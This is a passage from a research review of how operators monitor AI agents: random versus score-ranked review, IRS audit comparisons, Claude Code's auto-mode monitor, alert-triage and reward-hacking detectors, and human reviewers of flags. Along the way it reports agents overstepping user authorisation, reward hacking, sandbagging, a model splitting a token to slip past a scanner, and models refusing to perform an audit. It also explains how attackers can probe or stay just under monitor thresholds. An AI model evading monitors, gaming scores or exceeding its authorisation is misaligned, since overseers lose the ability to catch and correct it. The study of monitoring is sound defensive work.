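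De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the standard corrections often fail even when the records include everything relevant. These corrections give extra weight to labelled cases that resemble the unlabelled ones, so they can't help with a kind of case that never gets labelled. De-Arteaga and her colleagues suggest using experts' decisions as some of the missing labels where the experts consistently agree. This is risky if the experts are language models, which tend to make the same mistakes.

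The alternative is to give every case some chance of review and to record what the chance was. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) uses a small example to show why the record matters. Scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and auditors check every case above 0.5 but very few below it. If the true outcome equals the score, the audited cases average about 0.75. If it equals one minus the score, they average about 0.25. The true average is 0.5 both times, so the simple average of audited cases can be badly wrong in either direction. The standard remedy, the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, divides each finding $y_i$ by the probability $p_i$ that the rule would pick that case, and then averages over all $N$ cases:

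$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i\ \text{reviewed}} \frac{y_i}{p_i}.$$

A reviewed case that had a 1% chance of review therefore counts 100 times in the estimate. If $p_i$ is zero for some kind of case, the estimate leaves that kind out.

Random review gives only a rough check when harm is rare. If reviewers find no harm in a random sample of 1,000 unflagged trajectories, they can be 95% confident that the monitor missed no more than about 3,000 harmful ones. Such a review would expose a monitor that had stopped working, but it is far too imprecise to confirm a catch rate of 90%.

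### Tax audits

Since 1969, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has ranked individual tax returns by an unexplained score called the DIF score. A higher score means that an audit is more likely to be productive, but the formula is secret. The U.S. Code exempts the IRS from disclosing its standards for selecting returns if the Treasury Secretary determines that disclosure would seriously impair enforcement. The agency's counsel advised in an email that this rule covers a taxpayer's own DIF score (Tax Notes, *Scores Used to Flag Returns for Audit Not Subject to Disclosure*, 2019).

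The IRS selects returns for audit using a score that comes without reasons, but it gives examiners specific issues to check and records the reasons for its findings. According to *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by the agency's inspector general, TIGTA, a second model estimates what each line of a high-scoring return should contain, then sends the examiner the three most suspect issues. The examiner may drop any of these or add others. For mid-sized corporations, staff screen the returns that a model ranks as anomalous, but they don't see its scores, which should keep their judgment independent. When an audit changes the tax owed, the examiner lists every adjustment by issue.

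The score comes from random audits. Each year the National Research Program draws returns at random within groups defined by income and similar traits, and examiners check them almost line by line. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) explains that the IRS fits the DIF model only to these audits and excludes those that the score selected. This avoids the selective labels problem, but it also discards most of what examiners learn.

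The inspector general has objected to that. TIGTA's *Improvements in Return Scoring and Resource Allocation at the Strategic Level* (2019) found that for most classes of return, the audited returns with the highest scores brought in no more tax than those with lower scores, and recommended finding out why. The IRS refused, saying that the random audits supported its model and that these results contained nothing it could act on. A low-scoring return that was audited may have had something else against it, such as an offshore account, which weakens the comparison. But when a score's top cases bring in no more tax than the others, the score should be investigated, and random audits are a good way to do that. In 2025 the IRS agreed to follow similar advice about its newer models if it had the staff.

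Random audits are hard to protect when money is short, since they burden honest taxpayers and bring in little revenue. *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, states that the IRS's random audit programme covered about 14,200 returns for 2015 but only 4,000 for 2017, a cut the IRS attributes to declining resources. Under a redesign, only 1,500 of the 4,000 come from a random draw that includes every return, and the other 2,500 are returns likely to yield a large change. Targeted audits have shrunk as well. CFO Brew reports that the IRS lost about 36% of its examination and collection staff between fiscal year 2024 and January 2026, and that new audits of individuals fell by 30% in fiscal 2025, so some returns that would have been audited two years earlier no longer are.

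Even a random audit finds only the errors that the examiner notices. When the IRS adjusts statistically for errors that examiners miss, its estimate of underreported individual tax rises from $145 billion to $278 billion a year, and GAO found that the agency had not analysed the causes. A random review of AI trajectories has the same limit if reviewers are poor at recognising sabotage.

Henderson and colleagues asked whether one set of audits could both find unpaid tax and measure how much there is. They treated the random audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population, so they knew the true result for every return, and compared rules for picking 600 returns a year from more than 10,000. Their own rule is a weighted lottery in which returns are grouped by predicted risk, riskier groups are picked more often, and returns are drawn at random within each picked group. The estimate of unpaid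 tax is then corrected with the formula above.

| Rule | Tax found | Audits that changed nothing | Bias of the estimate | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted amount first | $43.6 million | 36.5% | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Weighted lottery | $41.5 million | 37.6% | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| Highest first, plus a small random share | $41.3 million | 38.3% | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Entirely random | $12.7 million | 53.1% | 1.5% | 14.7% |

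The lottery gave up about 5% of the revenue and removed almost all of the bias. But in a single run its estimate was typically off by about 31% (last column), compared with about 10% for the rule that added a small random share to a ranked list. Henderson and colleagues still prefer the lottery, because public policy needs an estimate with a guarantee. Averaging over many years also reduces noise but not bias. An operator that wants to know this month whether its monitor has failed might reasonably choose the simpler ranked-list rule.

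Errors in tax returns are far more common than harmful trajectories in the example. Of the randomly chosen returns, 47% led to a change of at least $200, so 600 random audits uncover hundreds of errors, while 600 random trajectories would most likely contain no harm. Weighting the sample is still useful in AI monitoring. If five of the ten missed trajectories were among the 10,000 that scored just below the threshold, 1,000 random reviews from that group would have a 41% chance of finding at least one missed trajectory, compared with 1% for 1,000 drawn from all unflagged cases.

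### Choosing what people look at

An alternative to ranking cases by score is learning to defer, a family of methods in which a system hands a case to a person when the person is more likely than the model to get it right. Similarly, in the Gemini cascade, a language model examines only cases in the uncertain middle of the probe's scores. Unlike ranking, these methods skip cases whose scores are high enough to settle them. If harm is as rare as in the example, though, they mostly select the same cases as ranking. Even a flag with a reason has only a 12.6% chance of being right, so the most suspicious cases are also the most uncertain.

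Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, apply this thinking within a case and ask which aspects of it a person should judge. Their test material was 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. A language model scored each paper on ten aspects, such as novelty and clarity, and a rule chose a few aspects for human judgment. In its simplest form, the rule ranks each aspect $j$ by

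$$\beta_j^2 \times \mathrm{Var}(H_j^{\perp}),$$

where $H_j^{\perp}$ is the part of the human judgment that the model's scores cannot predict and $\beta_j$ is how strongly that part bears on the final result. The size of the model's error does not matter in itself. A model that rates every paper two points too high is easy to correct, but one that gives every paper the same rating leaves a person with a lot to add.

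With three human judgments per paper, the predictions were about as accurate as with all ten. Choosing aspects at random did much worse, as did choosing those where the model and the reviewers seemed most likely to disagree. But the rule picked the same three aspects for every paper, so a fixed checklist would have worked equally well. Also, a language model had extracted the "human" judgments from old reviews, so the study does not show that real reviewers would decide better.

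The system uses the model's scores and short reason codes to select aspects, because their meaning stays the same across papers. The written rationale goes to the reviewer, who can compare it with the paper. Tan and colleagues recommend asking for the reviewer's judgment before showing the rationale, since reading it first can anchor that judgment. Under this design, a monitor can select cases for review without a written explanation, which becomes useful only once someone opens the case.

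The rule never selected ethics. At most 3.8% of the reviews discussed it, so the human judgments hardly varied and the formula gave it almost no value. A rare and serious kind of harm could be left out of a monitor's review queue for the same reason. Tan and colleagues propose having humans judge such aspects in every case and fully reviewing a random fraction of cases. Always having humans judge ethics added one question per paper and barely changed prediction accuracy.

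### Keeping the selection unpredictable

Everything so far treats harmful cases as if they stayed put, but an attacker who knows the selection rule can move. If reviewers never look below a score of 0.80, an attacker will try to stay at 0.79. If they read everything, nobody attacks, the reviews find nothing, and the operator is tempted to stop paying for them. Game theorists call this an inspection game, and its solution usually involves chance: the inspector checks each case with some probability, high enough that breaking the rules doesn't pay. If an attacker gains $G$ by escaping notice and loses $F$ when caught, the probability of review has to exceed

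$$\frac{G}{G + F}.$$

A secret score offers some of the same protection as a lottery, but it is more fragile, because a lottery works even when everyone knows the odds. An attacker who runs many sessions can learn roughly where the score's threshold lies by seeing which ones the operator interrupts, and will learn faster if the operator explains each interruption.

Deterrence also depends on what the attacker believes and fears. TIGTA cites research suggesting that the perceived risk of an audit makes taxpayers more honest, even if they are never audited. An AI agent with a hidden goal may not weigh penalties like this, although a person trying to hijack an agent might. Even if an agent ignores penalties, random review means that a low score doesn't guarantee it will go unchecked.

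How much this achieves depends on how often the misconduct recurs. Reviewing 1,000 of the 989,911 unflagged trajectories gives each one about a 0.1% chance of review, which deters an attacker only if it would lose about 1,000 times as much by getting caught as it would gain by escaping. If an agent misbehaves in 1,000 sessions, there is a 63% chance that a reviewer opens at least one of them. An agent that does all of its damage in a single session has a 99.9% chance of escaping review, and even if a reviewer opens that session, the damage may already be done.

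## Tests of AI monitors with and without stated reasons

The worked example used guesses for how often a search for a reason succeeds: 80% of the time for true flags and 5% for false ones. Anthropic has published something close to a real measurement of these rates. In the auto mode of its coding agent, Claude Code, a language model first judges each risky action with only a yes or no. If the answer is to block the action, the model judges it again with written reasoning.

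### Claude Code's auto mode

By default, Claude Code asks the user's permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accept 93% of these requests, and Anthropic says that over time they stop paying close attention to what they approve. They can turn the requests off, but then nothing checks the agent. In auto mode, which Anthropic described in March 2026, a monitor, rather than the user, decides what to approve.

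Most actions never reach that monitor. Reading and searching files changes nothing, so the software lets the agent do it freely. It also allows edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo. The monitor checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the machine. It applies a written policy with more than twenty default rules on what to block, such as mass deletion, switching off logs or searching for passwords. It must also decide whether the user authorised the action. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches, and it issued a command to delete branches from the shared copy of the code. Auto mode would block this, because the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

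The monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't persuade the monitor to approve something. It also removes the results of the agent's tools, because a file or web page may contain planted instructions. Adding both back made the monitor worse at judging overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user would approve. METR had a similar problem when it investigated the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. According to Hall and Thompson, one of the models METR used often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

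In the yes-or-no stage, the monitor follows an instruction to "err on the side of blocking" and answers in a single token. If the answer is to block, the reasoning stage gets the same input with a request to reason carefully, and its verdict is final. Because the reasoning stage reviews only blocked actions, adding it can lower false positives or raise misses, but not the reverse.

| Test set | Error | Yes-or-no stage alone | Both stages |
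|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff's sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions let through | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Dangerous actions let through | 1.8% | 5.7% |

### What the reasoning stage saves and costs

At these rates, the reasoning stage upholds 89% of the correct flags on overeager actions and just under 5% of the false flags, close to what the worked example assumed. When the reasoning stage upholds a flag, the odds that the flag is correct rise about 19-fold.

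Suppose that ten of every 10,000 actions are dangerous. The yes-or-no stage flags about nine of them along with 849 harmless ones, so about 1% of its flags are correct. After the reasoning stage, about eight dangerous and 40 harmless actions remain blocked, and precision is 17%. The reasoning has removed about 810 false blocks and let through about one more dangerous action. Acting on the bare flag is better only if a miss costs more than this many false blocks:

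$$\frac{9{,}990 \times (0.085 - 0.004)}{10 \times (0.17 - 0.066)} \approx 780.$$

The figure falls to about 77 if 100 of the 10,000 actions are dangerous, and rises to about 7,800 if only one is. Using the miss rates for synthetic leaks instead of those for overeager actions gives about 2,100. If each false block wastes ten cents' worth of an agent's time, 780 of them cost $78, which is trivial compared with a deleted production database. An operator might reasonably act on unexplained flags for a few irreversible commands and wait for the reasoning on everything else.

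The miss rates are uncertain, though, because they come from only 52 actions. The 17% rate represents nine misses and is compatible with a true rate of about 9% to 30%. The increase over the yes-or-no stage comes from about five cases. Anthropic also tuned that stage to catch more of these same 52 actions, so its 6.6% miss rate probably understates how often it would miss others.

A bigger problem with reading the table as a test of reasoning is that the blocking threshold changed too. The yes-or-no stage was told to lean towards blocking, and the reasoning stage was not. Any monitor that needs stronger evidence to block will raise fewer false alarms and miss more, whether or not it writes out its reasoning. To isolate the effect of reasoning, Anthropic would have to tune a yes-or-no monitor until it also blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, and then compare the misses.

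A rough calculation suggests that the reasoning did contribute. It assumes that the monitor's suspicion scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for harmless actions and one for dangerous ones. The error rates of the yes-or-no stage determine the distance between the curves. Moving that stage's threshold until it blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions would raise misses on overeager actions to about 41%, compared with the 17% that Anthropic measured. For synthetic leaks, the calculation gives 21%, compared with a measured 5.7%. This is weak evidence because real suspicion scores may not follow such curves, but the results on both test sets support the same conclusion.

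Anthropic found that in most of the misses, the monitor had identified the danger but then wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" as permission to force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Engineers found this pattern by reading the monitor's written reasoning, and a bare "no" would have hidden it. But that reasoning also led the monitor to allow actions it had correctly identified as dangerous. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

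### What happens after a block

When the monitor blocks an action, the agent keeps working. It receives the reason for the block and an instruction to look for a safer way to do the task without trying to get around the block. If the monitor blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, the software stops the agent and asks the user to step in. If no user is present, the software ends the process.

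This limits the harm from false positives, since most of them cause only a single retry. If every flag ended the session, about 55% of harmless sessions with 200 judged actions would be shut down, assuming independent errors. Under auto mode's rule, they lose only a retry or two, so by the expected-cost rule a block needs much weaker evidence than a shutdown. The yes-or-no stage alone would still block about 17 harmless actions in a session of that length. That is close to the limit of twenty, so acting on unexplained flags would often call in a person unnecessarily.

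Giving a reason for a denial also helps the agent retry with less wasted effort. A bare denial doesn't show whether the problem was the file, the command or the destination, so the agent's next attempt may have the same fault. Anthropic reports no comparison of denials with and without a reason, so the size of this benefit is unknown.

Fixing the problem given as the reason for a denial may not be enough for the next request to succeed, even if the reason is true. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) studied explanations of denied requests under seven sets of rules, including software access controls and US benefit rules. In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above the limit and also owned a suitable home, and either fact alone made it ineligible. A language model truthfully explained that the family's assets were too high. If the family had brought its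 assets under the limit and reapplied, it would still have been denied because it owned the home.

Arunkumar gives an exact condition. Let $\Delta$ be the facts that an explanation cites and that the requester can change without asking for something else. Let $R_1, \dots, R_k$ be the minimal sets of such facts that are each enough for a denial. Changing what the explanation cites can reverse the decision only if

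$$\Delta \cap R_i \neq \emptyset \quad \text{for every } i.$$

A single true reason fails this test whenever another reason for denial shares no fact with it. Across 20 language models, 37% of the explanations that stated one true reason in full would have left the requester denied. When several independent reasons applied, checking whether the stated reason was correct detected these failures no better than chance. Asking for every rule the request broke improved the results of every openly available model that had room to improve.

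An agent in auto mode faces more than twenty blocking rules. If a command breaks two of them and the denial mentions only one, the agent may fix that violation and be blocked again, which brings it closer to the limit of three blocks in a row. Listing every violation would avoid this, but it would also help an agent trying to get around the rules. The OpenAI model that split an access token into fragments needed to know only that a scanner had flagged the token.

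### Second looks at security alerts

Auto mode's reasoning stage starts afresh from the same input. A monitor can also review its own decision, but this has gone badly in security work. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, replayed four days of recorded activity on a computer network through standard security software. They took 1,247 of the resulting alerts, including 225 from a staged attack, and gave them one at a time to the language model GPT-4.1. For each alert, the model searched the logs for evidence, then either dismissed the alert or sent it to a human analyst.

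Of five common ways to organise this work, the simplest did best. The model made up to three searches and gave its answer, and it still dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts. Two of the other methods had the model review its decision within the same conversation:

| Review method | Wrong decisions repaired | Right decisions broken | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine: criticise the answer and revise it | 16 | 79 | False alarms rose from 8 to 65 |
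| Chain-of-Verification: write checking questions, answer them, revise | 25 | 132 | Attacks caught fell from 121 to 67 |

More text made these decisions worse, and in opposite directions. In 74 of its 95 reversals, Self-Refine had retrieved no new record and only reinterpreted what it already had.

The models also gave too much weight to searches that found nothing. With a method called ReAct, in which the model chooses each search based on the results of the last, it dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when all its searches came back empty and 30.3% when at least one returned a record. An empty search is evidence that an alert is harmless only if the search was good enough to find signs of a real attack, and these searches often weren't good enough.

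Tsegai and colleagues then built a system called AIDA, in which one model gathers evidence and proposes a verdict that cites specific records. Another model challenges the verdict without seeing the reasoning behind it. A judge decides between them, and may dismiss an alert only with positive evidence that it is harmless or after a thorough search. On the same alerts and with the same underlying model, AIDA missed seven of 225 attacks (3.1%). It sent 18.4% of alerts to analysts, about the same as the share that were real attacks.

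The study's breakdown indicates that AIDA missed fewer attacks mainly because it searched better before committing to a verdict, while the independent review made its flags more precise. On a subset of 300 alerts containing 54 attacks, the evidence-gathering model alone caught 50, as many as the full system. The challenger and the judge together cut false alarms on the subset from five to one, but there were nine when the challenger had the last word. In the main run, the judge overturned 31 verdicts, all of them false alarms and all correctly.

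The alerts may have been too easy to classify. In this sample, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules that no harmless alert had triggered, so an analyst who knew this could have caught 98% of the attacks, with no false alarms, by checking only which rule each alert came from. Tsegai and colleagues also adjusted AIDA's instructions on 170 other alerts from the same recording. It is somewhat reassuring that AIDA, with its instructions unchanged, caught 19 of the 20 attack alerts in a second recording and raised two false alarms. The quality of the underlying model also mattered. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the same procedure caught only five of the 54 attacks in the subset.

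### Right flags with wrong reasons

The triage study measured only whether each verdict was right, so an explanation mattered only through its effect on the verdict. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) also checked whether the explanations were true. Its test concerned reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without doing the work the score is meant to measure.

The agent's task was to match orders with delivery records. It could see its score, which was the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete. It could cheat by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking orders complete without evidence. An honest agent that entered some wrong quantities could get the same score and do the same amount of correct work as a cheating one. To tell the cases apart, Kezendirane replayed each episode, undid the suspected trick and checked whether the score fell.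 A small agent tried to cheat in 14 of 60 episodes and failed honestly in 35.

| Monitor | Cheating attempts caught | Honest failures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, told to look for the two known tricks | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, told to judge by the effect on the score | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, told to judge by the effect on the score | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 |
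| A program with one rule for each known trick | 14 of 14 | 1 of 35 |

All three language-model monitors had to give reasons and cite the events they relied on, so asking for reasons doesn't explain the differences between them. Changing the small monitor's prompt traded misses for false alarms, while a more capable model gave a better balance. *RH-Detect* (2026), which tested six models as detectors of reward hacking, also found large differences. At the same threshold, the false-positive rate was 2.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and 35.3% for GPT-5 Nano. That gap is almost as large as the one auto mode's reasoning stage produces.

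Kezendirane then tested a trick that no prompt mentioned. A scripted agent raised the share of orders marked complete by padding its list with easy orders from outside the task and completing them. The test included 25 such episodes and 25 honest failures with the same number of unfinished orders. Given the full log, the small monitor flagged all 25 padded episodes and none of the honest ones, but every explanation it gave was false. It described the agent as removing required orders from the list, when the agent had added extra ones. Gemini flagged none of the padded episodes, yet when told to judge by the effect on the score, it mentioned the extra work in all 25 explanations.

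An operator who accepted only flags that described the misconduct correctly would have rejected 25 correct flags here. The small monitor's descriptions were wrong, but it cited the right event every time, so a reviewer who opened the log at that point would have found the padding. This success was fragile, since the same monitor flagged 15 of the 25 honest failures once it received extra evidence about each change of state. It may simply have reacted to any change in the list. All the padded episodes also came from one script.

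Gemini's failure resembles the misses in auto mode, where the monitor also identified the act but then judged it acceptable. In both cases, the monitor's text contained information that was missing from its verdict. A person reading Gemini's explanations could have spotted the trick, but nobody reads the explanations for cleared cases unless some are randomly selected for review.

AI auditors did better in tests on more realistic transcripts, though these tests don't isolate the effect of written reasons. METR (2025) had people label transcripts of agents working on its benchmarks, and found that the best monitors caught about 80% to 90% of misbehaviour at a false-positive rate of 5%. Hall and Thompson repeated the test in 2026 with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At the same false-positive rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about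 80% of the sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. Most of the sandbagging was artificial: researchers had told the agents to underperform, then edited that instruction out of the agents' reasoning. Two of the newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to do the audit.

Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but don't look feasible where it is important to catch nearly every case. In the example of a million trajectories, a 5% false-positive rate would mean about 50,000 false alarms, compared with fewer than 100 catches.

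### Whether a reason shows what drove the verdict

The reason given for a block in auto mode comes from the reasoning stage. It can't explain why the yes-or-no stage raised the flag, since that stage ran earlier and left no text. The stated reason might also omit what actually determined the reasoning stage's own verdict.

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately describes the computation that produced the answer. Nobody can read that computation directly, so researchers test faithfulness through the model's behaviour. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes a method in which a predictor sees a model's answer and reasoning for one input, then predicts its answer to a slightly altered one. Faithful reasoning should improve the prediction. In the payments case, if the monitor cited the configuration file as its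 reason but the score stayed at 0.91 after the step involving that file was removed from the log, the score came from something else.

Monitorability differs from faithfulness in that it means an outside reader can recover a particular fact about a model's behaviour from its reasoning, such as whether a hint changed the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) presents two studies in which evidence for one property did not carry over to the other. One study had causal evidence bearing on faithfulness, but a monitor with full information about the task still failed. In the other, a monitor succeeded although nobody had verified that the reasoning was faithful. A monitor's good record is therefore weak evidence that its stated reasons are the real ones, and Kezendirane's small monitor is an extreme case.

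*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a plausible rationale shows only that a model can write rationales. Such rationales may still suggest hypotheses or help people label data, and a monitor's stated reason can likewise suggest what to check in the log.

There is direct evidence that irrelevant cues can shape both verdicts and reasons, though it comes from models that judge summaries, not agents. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, gave language models pairs of summaries, one by a language model and one by an older method. They kept the texts fixed and changed only the labels. The labels were absent, correct, swapped, or replaced by a credible badge that carried no information. If $X$ is the text and $C$ the label, a judge that relies only on the evidence should satisfy

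$$P(\text{verdict} \mid X, C) = P(\text{verdict} \mid X),$$

and its explanations should not change with the label either. The judges fell well short of this. Tapwal and colleagues also designed measures for cases in which the label left the verdict alone and changed only the justification, since a check on verdicts would never notice these. Longer or more confident wording could sway both verdict and explanation even when the two summaries were otherwise identical.

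Agents' logs contain many similar cues, such as reassuring comments in code or a folder named "test". An operator could run the same experiment on a monitor by changing those details in old logs while keeping the actions the same.

One remedy that worked for summaries was to lock the judge's evidence before it gave a verdict. The judge writes notes on each criterion and quotes the passages it relies on. The software then locks the notes, and the judge must score the summaries from them alone. This made verdicts and explanations markedly less sensitive to labels than asking the judge to reason through the same criteria without locked notes. AIDA's thesis with cited records follows a similar principle. A monitor that gives its score first and explains it afterwards lacks this protection, because it is then justifying a score it has already given.

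Training a model to report problems can also make its stated reasons less reliable. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained an auditor to question other models and find behaviours that researchers had planted in them. They first tried two simple rewards, one for how concerning the results looked and one that depended on the planted behaviour. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings, or to state conclusions it had not established. Training worked better when a judge compared two investigations of the same model and half of each batch was models with nothing to find. Without those models, false positives did not stay low. A monitor rewarded for persuasive reasons is likely to give them for false flags too.

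A monitor can avoid much of this difficulty if its reasons can be checked against the record. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a detector for agents that reach an answer without doing the work. The reason it gives most often is fabrication, meaning that the agent's answer matches the correct value but that value appears in no output of any program the agent ran and in nothing the agent read. Anyone with the log can check this. Researchers checked by hand all 63 runs that the detector had marked as cheating for two of the models and confirmed every verdict. They also inserted correct answers into runs that the detector had cleared. It flagged 36 of the 38 runs in which the answer had no source, and only two of the 45 in which the agent's code had written the answer.

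Checkable accusations like this exist only for misconduct that someone has already defined. Kezendirane's two-rule program caught all 14 attempts at the known tricks, and each flag came with a category and an event to check, but it flagged none of the 25 padded episodes.

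## Experiments with people who review flags

The worked examples assumed that a reviewer who opens a harmful case always recognises it. In experiments, people do much worse, and what a monitor shows them affects which mistakes they make. Much of the evidence comes from email security, fraud control and content moderation, where professionals already review machine-made flags.

### A trial of phishing triage

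Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested a Microsoft product that judges whether an email is phishing, meaning an attempt to trick the recipient into giving up a password or opening a harmful file. Bono recruited 167 security analysts from outside the company. Each judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious, and earned more for being fast and accurate. Bono assigned the analysts at random to three groups:

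- 52 got the emails in random order and heard nothing about AI;
- 59 got a queue with the emails that the triage agent judged malicious at the front, but did not know that anything had sorted it;
- 56 got the same sorted queue, along with the agent's verdict on each email and a short written rationale.

In normal use the product closes the emails it judges harmless, so analysts never see them. In the trial, analysts judged all 25 emails, and Bono then calculated what would have happened if they had seen only the flagged ones. By that calculation, analysts who saw verdicts and rationales would have found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. About 83% of the gain would have come from sorting the queue and hiding the emails judged harmless, and 17% from showing the verdicts and rationales.

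Much of the 83% comes from removing harmless emails from the queue. Only 11 of the 93 emails in the collection were malicious, and the triage agent classified all 93 correctly, so hiding the rest raised the malicious share of the queue from 12% to 100%. With a less accurate agent and more malicious emails, the gain fell to about threefold, although the split stayed the same. Filtering has the same effect with monitors of AI agents. In the million-trajectory example, reading only flagged cases raises the share of harmful ones from 0.01% to 0.89%, an 89-fold gain, even if the monitor gives no reasons for its flags.

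The remaining 17% can't be attributed to rationales alone, because no group saw verdicts without them. The verdict also appeared on the main screen, while the rationale was in a separate file. The productivity figures rest on timings that the paper reports inconsistently. It gives 2.8 seconds per malicious email and 1.8 per harmless one for the group with verdicts, but an average of 50.5 seconds over all emails. Bono also works for the company that makes the product. The accuracy results don't depend on the timings, and they are less favorable.

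### When the verdict is wrong

The triage agent made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted some by reversing the verdict on a few emails and attaching a generic rationale that fitted the content. For example, an attack that imitated Microsoft 365 came with the rationale for a genuine Microsoft 365 message. Each analyst's queue contained one planted miss and one planted false alarm.

| Agent's verdict | Analyst's mistake | Control group | Group shown verdict and rationale |
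|---|---|---|---|
| "Harmless", wrongly | Missed the attack | 17% | 46% |
| "Harmless", correctly | Called the email malicious | 35% | 14% |
| "Malicious", wrongly | Called the email malicious | 48% | 54% |
| "Malicious", correctly | Missed the attack | 18% | 12% |

Analysts followed a "harmless" verdict whether or not it was right, so they raised many fewer false alarms but missed almost three times as many attacks. The differences in the last two rows are not statistically significant, and Bono concludes that analysts don't automatically accept "malicious" verdicts.

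The analysts' review of those verdicts was still a weak filter. They confirmed 88% of the true flags and 54% of the false ones, so a confirmation multiplied the odds of harm by only about 1.6. The reasoning stage of Claude Code's auto mode multiplied them by about 19, though on a different task. The planted false alarms may have been unusually hard to recognize, since Bono used only five emails and each had to plausibly fit a "malicious" rationale.

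Bono treats the 46% as a further argument for hiding the emails that the agent clears, because analysts will mostly agree with the agent anyway. But the analysts still caught 54% of the attacks that the agent had wrongly cleared, and they would have missed all of those if the emails had been hidden. The figure seems a better argument for hiding the agent's verdict from analysts. Similarly, an operator that samples unflagged trajectories at random should not tell reviewers that the monitor cleared them. If reviewers of agents behaved like these analysts, knowing the verdict would cut their catch rate from 83% to 54%, and the operator would underestimate the missed harm by about a third.

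### Evidence, reasoning and verdicts

The phishing trial can't show whether the verdict or the rationale misled people. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, separated the two effects. Crowd workers judged whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, were factually accurate. An AI fact-checker did the same task by searching the web, quoting evidence and reasoning about each claim, then gave a verdict with a confidence level.

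The fact-checker was right about 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for people working alone. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better. These are the cases that an operator would send to a person. Jain and colleagues compared ten groups, averaging 72 people each, on these sentences. One group had no help, and the others saw different parts of the fact-checker's output.

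Showing people the search results and quoted evidence, without any reasoning or verdict, was the only form of help that improved accuracy overall. People who saw this evidence were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for those without help. On sentences the fact-checker had judged correctly, the evidence raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. On sentences the fact-checker had misjudged, people who saw the evidence did no worse than those without help.

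Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict made people more accurate when the fact-checker was right (86%) and significantly less accurate than unaided people when it was wrong, and the two effects cancelled out. A verdict with a confidence level also misled people. The harm from a verdict alone came close to statistical significance but did not reach it. The persuasive parts of the output therefore did the damage, which counts against requiring a reason for every interruption.

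With practice, the same pool of workers became much better at the task, and in a later round evidence no longer made a measurable difference. The full output with verdict and confidence now made them less accurate than no help. Engineers who review flags every day are probably more like these practised workers than the beginners, although checking a sentence against the web is simpler than judging three hours of an agent's work.

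Related studies suggest that the way a system presents its answer matters. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that when people saw a model's two most likely answers instead of one, their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly and did not change significantly on the others. Having to choose between two answers may have kept people thinking. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an assistant for a security team that gathers evidence from several systems and drafts a report, but leaves the decision to the analyst.

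Well before monitors of AI agents existed, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) found that explanations increased blind trust in an AI's advice. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reviewed later experiments and found the same pattern in many of them. In some, even poor explanations raised people's trust.

### Scores and explanations for fraud analysts

Two older experiments tested scores and explanations on professionals with real cases. Both concerned an online retailer whose fraud model approves low-scoring payments, declines high-scoring ones and sends those in between to human analysts. The explanations came from three standard methods, LIME, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter, which estimate how much each feature of a payment moved the score. Analysts saw the six most influential features, in red if they raised the score and in green if they lowered it.

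In *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), three analysts judged 200 payments from the transaction data alone, 200 with the model's score added, and 300 with each type of explanation. They were right 62% of the time with the data alone and 51% with the score, which is about chance, since half the payments were fraudulent. With explanations they were right 57% to 60% of the time. The score made them faster but less accurate, and explanations seemed to recover part of the lost accuracy, though that recovery was not statistically significant.

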